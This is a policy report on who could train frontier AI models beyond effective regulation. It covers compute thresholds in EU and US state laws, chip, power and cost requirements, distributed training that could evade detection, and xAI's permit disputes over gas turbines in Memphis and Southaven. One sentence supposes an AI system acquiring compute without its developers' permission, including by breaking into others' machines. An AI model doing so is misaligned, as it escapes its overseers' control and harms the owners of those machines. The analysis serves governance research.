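# Frontier AI training beyond effective regulation: who could attempt it, and at what scale

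## What it means for AI training to be beyond regulation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models by running an enormous body of data through tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws on such models, all of which depend on an authority being able to find out who is training what and act on what it finds. This may not be possible everywhere. Judging where it isn't requires a measure of the size of a training run and a standard for what it would take to regulate one.

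The usual measure is compute. The word has two uses: it can mean the processing capacity of a set of chips, or the total number of operations that a developer spends on a model. The total comes in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. A chip has a speed in FLOP per second, a training run has a total in FLOP, and simple multiplication leads from one to the other:

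total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number formats common in training. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation therefore do about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They reach a total of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. A hundred thousand H100s at the same utilisation reach 10^26 in about 29 days.

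A compute threshold is a quantity of compute above which a law, or a proposed agreement, imposes duties or a ban. Thresholds appeal to lawmakers because developers have to buy or rent the chips, so they know roughly how much compute they will use in advance, and because few developers come near the threshold. The European Commission says its threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and estimates that a run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. In the findings that open its frontier AI law, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose serious catastrophic risks too, and may then need a separate law.

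### Three tests, and three ways to fail them

Regulation of a training run is effective when an authority can learn of the run, order a change to it, and enforce the order before the run ends. The change could be a halt, tighter security around the weights, or a safety evaluation halfway through.

Governments may find it hard to learn that a training run is happening. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that governments often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. Neither the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, nor the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had developed practical ways to check these reports, such as random inspections. Heim and colleagues propose enlisting compute providers, the firms that run the data centers.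 From billing records and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. It can also cut the customer off. But without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot currently tell what the model is learning from or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some leading AI companies run their own data centers or have exclusive ties to the firms that do. They want the same duties to apply in these cases, but a company's records on itself provide little independent evidence.

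The deadline in the last test needs defending, because much regulation works well after the fact. A government worried about what the public can buy may be content to block the sale of a finished model. But a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy, a thief can steal, and the company can use internally without selling. For a government worried about those things, an order that arrives after training ends is too late to prevent the model's existence. As the arithmetic above shows, there may be little time to act. A six-month investigation is quick for most regulators but takes much longer than a 29-day run.

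The tests must also specify an authority, because a training run in Shanghai is beyond California's reach but well within Beijing's. Escaping every regulator in the world is much harder than escaping only the one that wants to stop the run. A government may also know about a cluster (a set of chips linked closely enough to train one model together) and be able to shut it down, but have no law on what happens inside. That government has the power to regulate the cluster, and its parliament could pass the law it lacks.

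Runs can fail the tests in three ways. The simplest is that no rule applies. American export rules restrict the sale of the best AI chips to China, but for a long time they did not cover rental, so Chinese developers could rent computing power on those chips in data centers elsewhere without evading the restriction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department moved against this loophole only with an interim rule of 16 November 2026.

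Training can also be beyond regulation when a rule applies but is enforced too late or never. The EU's rules for the largest models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The European Commission's power to impose penalties began a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to *لائحة الشفافية للاتحاد الاوروبي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل حيز التنفيذ*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada Elbalad. A developer could have started and finished several large runs in that year, before the Commission could fine it for breaking the rules.

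The remaining possibility is that a rule applies and the operator hides the run. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and a major Nvidia customer, is a similar case, though it concerns chips and not a known training run. The company is accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. The allegations remain unproven, and a Commerce Department spokesman maintained that the department had followed proper procedure. If the allegations are true, concealment gave Megaspeed time and slow enforcement added about a year, so a single case can fall into more than one category.

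### The laws that count operations

Two laws in force in December 2026 attach duties to a stated amount of training compute. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and classes it as a model "with systemic risk". The Commission can also decide to put a model trained with less compute in that class. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the high-impact condition or the provider learns that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. If the Commission has serious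 concerns, it can request further safeguards or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for such providers is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act covers only models that a company places on the European market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* stresses. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A company that trains a model of any size purely for research and keeps it in-house therefore has no obligations under these articles.

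California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The full text, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward that total. The law applies to anyone who has trained a model above the threshold or has started training one with the intention of passing it. All of these "frontier developers" must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

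"Large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of the risks from using their models internally. The state can learn about unreleased models from these summaries, but a developer could complete three consecutive 29-day training runs between quarterly reports.

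SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state that a training run has begun, and it does not give the state power to halt one. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, which only the Attorney General can seek. If a run at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, one at 10^26 costs hundreds of millions at the same price per operation, so a single penalty is at most about 1% of the cost of the run. The penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. A newly founded company with rich backers and no sales could pass 10^26 FLOP and ignore its reporting duties without facing that fine, as long as no affiliate had enough revenue to make it "large". The law does protect certain employees who report dangers at developers of any size, and a whistleblower may be a more serious threat than the fine to a company that wants to keep quiet.

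Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 caps training compute. A developer may use as much as it can pay for, provided that it completes the required paperwork and manages the risks.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires a transparency report before or at a model's release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version used compute to decide which developers counted as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amended law uses revenue instead, which raises the same question about well-funded newcomers. In Illinois, Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party, according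 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York and Illinois both require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Neither law takes effect until 1 January 2027, and Illinois's requirements for audits and a risk framework start only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will be the first outside review of developers required in any of the three states, but because they are yearly, they will mostly find runs that have already ended. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that only the attorney general can enforce the laws in each of the three states, so private individuals and rival companies cannot sue under them.

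At the federal level there is only a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026. It would cover developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and one of its sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. The Trump administration has tried to override the state laws by executive order and similar means, but none of these attempts is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

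No binding international limit on AI training existed by December 2026. The closest thing to a global AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and was still not in force two years later. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not address the size of training runs. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and only the EU had deposited one as of September 2026, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.

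The talks of autumn 2026 did not change this. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which does not itself limit training (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it concerns the use of AI, not its training. Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A UN conference on autonomous weapons, which ended on 21 November, decided to continue discussing a possible accord until 2028 (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*). A treaty that would forbid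 training runs above 10^24 FLOP exists only as a proposal.

### What gives a state a hold on a training run

A law reaches a run only through some fact that connects the run to the state, a jurisdictional hook. Five of them matter here.

- Territory: a state governs what happens on its own soil, and New York's law, for instance, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, in the words that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes.
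- Nationality: a state can bind its own citizens, and the companies that incorporate under its law, even when they work abroad.
- Flag or registry: a ship on the high seas answers to the state whose flag it flies, and a satellite to the state that has entered it in its register of space objects.
- Market access: a state can set conditions for selling a model to its residents, and in this way the EU Act reaches models that companies train abroad.
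- Chip supply: a state that controls the design or manufacture of advanced chips can restrict who buys them and, as with the American rule of 16 November, who may rent them.

These hooks are not equally strong in practice. A state with the training site on its territory can send in police and cut the power. The other hooks mostly work indirectly, through a person who may want to come home, a ship that has to call at a port, a customer, or a supplier. Several hooks can apply to a single run. If an American company trains on Nvidia chips in the Gulf and sells to Europeans, the United States has at least two hooks, the host country has one, and the EU has one. An operator trying to escape regulation has to deal with each of them separately.

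Four kinds of actor might try to train frontier AI beyond effective regulation. Private investors could finance a cluster and build it on land faster than officials react, or put it on a ship, a platform or a satellite. An existing AI company could move its training or its headquarters to a country with looser rules. States could host large clusters openly without limiting what anyone trains there, or run clusters secretly in breach of an agreement they had signed. An AI system acting without its developers' permission could pay for compute or break into other people's machines to get it.

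## What a frontier training run needs

Whichever of these actors makes the attempt, it has to assemble the same things: chips, electricity, cooling, a network, people to fix what breaks, and money. The formula for training compute shows how much of each. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second and 100 days have 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to

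100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, the network and the cooling roughly doubles that. The site therefore needs about 150 megawatts (MW).

A run of this size would be among the largest that outsiders have estimated. The website *Power & grid demand* reproduces the top of a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware behind AI. The list gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, 4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 3 × 10^26 for Grok 3. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after GPT-4.5, is listed at only 6 × 10^25, so a newer model doesn't always mean a larger run. The list has no figures for the closed flagship models that the leading companies released in 2026. Their training runs may have been much larger than Grok 4's, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

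The rest of this report uses three yardsticks: 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold; 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest run with a public estimate; and a site with 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of power for its computing equipment, about the size of the largest now operating. The chips at such a site, whatever their make, have very roughly the computing power of a million H100s, or a million H100-equivalents. The times below assume that every chip works on a single run at 40% utilisation.

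| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 100 days | Time on 100,000 H100s | Time on a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 145 days | 2 weeks |
| 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 2.7 years | 100 days |

In November 2026 the largest operating AI data center was the 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. These figures, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), cover only computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40% at peak. Epoch estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three sites is uncertain.

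The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI puts the leading site at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million that July. Sites now under construction are slightly behind the power trend. The trend would produce a 2 GW site around September 2027, but Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site on Epoch's list, should pass 2 GW only in 2028.

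If this growth did continue, an actor that needed three years to build a 1 GW cluster would open it when the largest site was about twelve times as big. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, including overheads. A regulator will therefore usually have had a year or more to notice the construction, even though it may have only two weeks to stop a training run.

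### Chips

Chips have the fewest suppliers of all the inputs. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. Nearly all of these companies depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Memory now accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

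A handful of governments can therefore stop the flow of new chips, and the United States can restrict the widest range of them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so the US government claims authority even over chips that foreign companies make abroad. If it ordered Nvidia's chips withheld from a private investor, the investor could not buy comparable chips in bulk elsewhere.

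How quickly a cutoff works depends on where in the supply chain it falls. A ban on deliveries stops the next shipment, while withholding lithography machines takes years to have its full effect, because a factory that already has them can keep producing, though it still needs ASML's engineers and spare parts.

Neither measure affects chips that customers already own. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025. A 100-day run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 1% of that stock. At 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, it needs about 0.02%, or some 360 servers with eight H100s each. Supply controls are therefore strong against someone who wants to build a new gigawatt site, but they do little to stop someone from reaching the EU's threshold with chips already in circulation.

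China is the main exception to this dependence, because it is building its own supply chain around Huawei's Ascend chips. Its individual sites are still modest. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch projected, Horinger has about 77,000. At 40% utilisation, which may be generous for Huawei's hardware, it could complete 10^25 FLOP in four days. In about six months it could complete 5 × 10^26, so a site outside the Nvidia supply chain could in principle match the largest published run.

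### Power and cooling

A one-gigawatt site would draw more power than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW of AI data centers would take up about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. All three countries could still host a few one-gigawatt sites. American companies favour states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and requires fewer permits.

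A training site usually gets its electricity from the local utility, which the host government can order to disconnect the site within hours. An operator with its own gas turbines, as at the first Colossus site in Memphis, depends instead on a pipeline or fuel deliveries, which the host can also stop. A foreign state that objected to the run would have to persuade the host or attack the site.

Electricity is a small part of a training site's cost. Under the assumptions of Epoch AI's cost model, a 1 GW site in the United States uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about $0.6 billion at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 7% of the site's total annual cost of $8.5 billion. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise total costs by only about 7%, so expensive electricity alone will not keep an operator away from a remote location.

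Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. At sites with liquid cooling, a coolant carries the heat out of the server racks and transfers it to water, which releases it outdoors, as Epoch AI explains. Many firms make chillers, pumps and cooling towers for ordinary industry, so an embargo on this equipment would achieve little. But the equipment is useful to a regulator because it is large and stands in the open. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers partly by measuring their cooling equipment in satellite images, and checks the results against permits and company statements.

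Epoch's database mostly leaves out data centers that will have less than about 100 MW of computing equipment when complete, and Epoch says smaller ones are harder to find. A 100-day training run of 10^25 FLOP on modern chips needs only about 3 MW.

### Networks and repairs

Inside a site, the chips constantly exchange results through fast switches and optical cables. Nvidia and Broadcom supply much of this equipment, so a state that can cut off the supply of chips can generally cut off the supply of networking equipment too.

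The site's internet connection matters much less. Developers train language models on tokens, short pieces of text that average about four characters in English. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up around 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks that someone can carry to the site. Training could continue if the internet cable were cut, but engineers couldn't work remotely and the owner couldn't sell access to the finished model.

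Large clusters break down often. The best public record is Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3. During 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and one of a million about every three minutes. Newer hardware may fail more or less often.

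Even so, Meta kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time, mainly because software detected most failures and restarted the job from a saved copy. Engineers had to do major manual work only three times. Automatic recovery like this matters for sites that technicians can't easily visit. If every hardware fault had permanently disabled a whole eight-chip server, Meta would have lost about 16% of its cluster in the 54 days. That assumption is pessimistic, because a restart fixes many faults, and even then the run would have continued at reduced speed.

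A government that arrested the technicians, or forbade its citizens to work at the site, would therefore be more likely to slow a training run lasting a few months than to stop it. Over several years, the lack of repairs would ruin the cluster. Technicians are also potential witnesses, and an operator with something to hide may worry about that more than about broken servers.

### Money

A typical 1 GW site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a breakdown Epoch AI published in May 2026. With the gradual replacement of equipment included, the annual cost is $8.5 billion. It rises to about $13 billion if servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The model assumes a large American cloud company that buys Nvidia's GB200 systems and takes all its power from the grid; generators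 on site would probably cost extra.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports two other estimates of the up-front cost, about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein in late 2025 and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

If cost scales down in proportion from Epoch's figure, a cluster that could do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $5.5 billion, and one for 10^25 FLOP about $110 million. Small sites lose some economies of scale, so these estimates are probably too low, but a rich individual could still afford the cheaper cluster. Only the largest technology companies, some governments and their investment funds, and AI companies with access to very large loans or investments can afford the gigawatt site. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

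Governments can freeze accounts and forbid banks to lend, which is most effective before the operator buys the chips. After that, running the site for 100 days costs only about $250 million, which a backer could set aside in advance. Renting compute avoids the up-front cost, but the provider can probably recognise a large training job and cut the customer off, as Heim and colleagues argued.

### Training across many sites

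Everything so far has assumed a single site. An operator who split the chips among many smaller sites would find power more easily and be more likely to escape notice, but slow connections between sites have long made this difficult.

In the usual method, called data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different pieces of data. After every step, each group works out how the weights should change, the groups average their results, and all of them apply that average before continuing. This is impractical over ordinary internet connections, where Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters (weights), would take 5,000 years.

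Low-communication training reduces the exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Every worker, which may be a whole data center, starts a round with the same weights, θ. It trains alone on its own share of the data for a number of steps, H, and ends with slightly different weights; call those of worker m θ_m. The worker then reports only the difference:

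Δ_m = θ − θ_m

A coordinator averages these differences over all workers. Subtracting the average from θ would give the mean of the workers' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the new one and improves the model considerably. The coordinator then sends out the new weights and the next round begins. Because workers communicate only once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H.

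The drawback is that the workers' copies of the model diverge during a round, and averaging them may produce a worse model than training them together would have. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality from merging as the method's central limitation, but acknowledges evidence that DiLoCo can match or even beat data-parallel training on the same compute budget.

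In the original version, one slow or broken worker also held up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's asynchronous version, in which workers don't wait for one another. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges them in rotation, one per step, which keeps the load on the connection even. After a short grace period, the coordinator merges the updates that have arrived, giving more influence to workers that have processed more data. A worker that has failed can rejoin later.

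Google's team compared this with data-parallel training on a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The new method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth, with negligible loss of quality. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training. The team then simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, assuming one interruption per chip per year, nearly six times the rate Meta saw in 2024. The cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work with the new method and 58% with the old. In another test, the team trained a model on two generations of Google's chips together without loss of quality, which would suit an operator who has to use whatever chips are available.

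These models were small, and the largest in the comparisons had 9 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the 5-billion-parameter run used around 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/300 of the EU's threshold.

The largest well-documented training run over the ordinary internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens by volunteers who could join and leave as they liked and earned rewards through a blockchain. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, they computed for 20 minutes (30 steps), then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, which were compressed by a factor of more than 146. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time, on connections no faster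 than 500 megabits per second down and 110 up.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The two models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the training method itself lowers performance. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

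Two companies claim to have gone further, though both are describing their own products. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces distributed training at 100 billion parameters, using a different method in which each participant holds only part of the model. 0G says its framework, DiLoCoX, has scaled to 107 billion parameters, but it presents this as a demonstration of the framework and credits Covenant with the working model that anyone can download.

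At six operations per parameter per training token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of the largest published run. Google's team found that its distributed training method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which is a reason to expect the gap to narrow, but nobody has publicly shown this at frontier scale. A company or state with fast private cables between its sites would have a much easier task than Covenant's volunteers. Satellites face different constraints.

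Splitting a run across sites does not reduce the total chips, power or money it needs. With DiLoCo, each site must also be large enough to hold a full copy of the model. But if the method worked at that scale, fifteen 10 MW sites could together complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days, and each would be far below the size at which Epoch usually starts to track a data center. Satellite images might well miss the sites, but records of who bought the 145,000 chips would be more likely to reveal them.

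## Building ahead of permits: xAI in Memphis

Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-documented case of a private company building a frontier cluster faster than officials reacted. Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced the project on 5 June 2024 and installed the cluster in a disused Electrolux appliance factory. That September, Musk said that 100,000 H100s were running there and that the job had taken 122 days from start to finish. The 122-day figure is his own and depends on when the work began. The cluster was also much smaller than the 1 GW sites that took other builders at least a year.

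xAI built quickly in large part because it used an existing building and did not wait for the local utility to deliver all the power the cluster needed. It brought in gas turbines on trailers and generated electricity on site.

Neighbours noticed the turbines before any official mentioned them, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). SELC represents the site's opponents, so its timeline is one side's account, though most of its dates are easy to check. On 1 August 2024, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits in Memphis, for any permits covering the site, and the department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs that April showed 35. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 of them were running. Two weeks later, thermal images showed heat from more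 than 30.

The county considered temporary turbines exempt from permits. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025) reports that it classed them as "nonroad engines", a category meant for portable machinery. xAI maintained that it was following all local and federal rules. On 2 July 2025 the county approved the permit for 15 turbines. xAI removed the other 20 after SELC gave notice in June that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, would sue. By then the site had a new grid connection, so the threat of a lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the removal.

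Opponents appealed on 16 July. The local air pollution board heard the appeal five months later, on 15 December 2025, and after a seven-hour hearing dismissed it as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. Several members had voiced concern about the county's decisions, but the board did not decide whether xAI had needed a permit for the turbines it ran in the first year.

xAI did not have to wait for any of this. It trained Grok 3 at Colossus and released it in February 2025. A week after the county issued the permit, it released Grok 4, also trained there and still the largest run with a public estimate.

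The site, now called Colossus 1, has since grown to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips of several generations, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, together they could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 66 days.

### Colossus 2 and the plant across the state line

The second site, Colossus 2, is in Whitehaven, in the southwest of Memphis. Its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, where Shelby County has no authority. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the land for the plant on 16 July 2025, the day opponents appealed the Memphis permit.

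According to emails attached to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an xAI vice president wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) on 25 July about plans to generate power with turbines. MDEQ replied on 29 July. It understood that the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, so it required no air permit. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August. In mid-August xAI's consultants told MDEQ to expect 16. By 10 September they were planning for 18, and in December for 27, with a combined capacity of 495 MW.

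SELC counted six more turbines in March 2026, which made 33. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gives 57 by June. *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that there were 69 by the end of July, when the company agreed with MDEQ to remove all its temporary turbines by 2027.

"Temporary" meant up to 12 months, and the first turbines reached that limit in August 2026. MDEQ has since let some of the turbines run for five more months because their permanent replacements are late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The state had approved the replacements quickly, granting xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines 55 days after it applied on 14 January 2026. Getting the permit was probably a smaller obstacle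 here than getting the turbines. Buyers of some large gas turbines now wait more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

The 946 MW of computing equipment at Colossus 2 would need between 1,100 and 1,300 MW at peak, including cooling and other overheads, so the first 27 turbines could supply roughly two-fifths of the site's power. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports plans to expand to about 860,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in four buildings, and Musk has spoken of 1.2 million chips of that generation by the end of 2026. A GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 in training. With 860,000 of them, the finished complex would have about two million H100-equivalents and could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a week.

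SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI, though the court case still goes by the old name. In its May prospectus for a stock market listing, SpaceX disclosed that Grok 5 was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026). So SpaceX was training a frontier model at a site that drew power from turbines whose legality was before a federal court.

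### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

The federal Clean Air Act distinguishes stationary sources of pollution, such as factories and power plants, from mobile ones, such as cars, trains and construction machinery. In Mississippi a company needs a permit before it builds a stationary source, unless an exemption applies. If the source could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year, the company must also use the best available technology to control its emissions. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, a year. Mobile sources don't need a construction permit, and MDEQ classified the turbines as mobile because they sat on trailers and would be gone within a year.

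The NAACP replies that the turbines meet the legal definition of a stationary source. Federal emission standards apply to gas turbines above a certain size, and all 27 exceed it. Under those standards, a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle "for portability." Equipment subject to these standards counts as a stationary source under the Act. Mississippi's rules list 15 kinds of equipment that need no permit, and none of the exemptions depends on how long the equipment stays. The NAACP also argues that MDEQ cannot create a new exemption, because the state's rules are part of a plan that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved and that binds the state.

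On 9 January 2026, the EPA revised its standards for turbines and, according to SELC, stated that even portable or temporary ones require permits. xAI kept its turbines running and added more. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February that it intended to sue, sued on 14 April, and on 6 May asked the court for a preliminary injunction that would shut the turbines down while the case continued.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in June. It argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that it was unconstitutional for private citizens to enforce the Clean Air Act at all. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, urged the court to protect "vital state and national interests". The US Justice Department then tried to end the case from the other side. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it asked to join as a plaintiff and have the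 suit thrown out, on the ground that enforcing federal law is a job for the executive branch. It added that the suit endangered the power supply of AI systems that the military uses. The Pentagon relies on a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting, according to a statement by its chief AI officer quoted in Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

*EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the EPA's administrator backed the Justice Department's motion in July. This doesn't strictly contradict the agency's January statement, because the motion concerned who may enforce the permit rule, while the statement concerned what the rule requires. But it meant that no government body was now trying to enforce the rule against xAI. Mississippi had decided that no permit was necessary, and the federal government wanted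 the only pending enforcement action ended.

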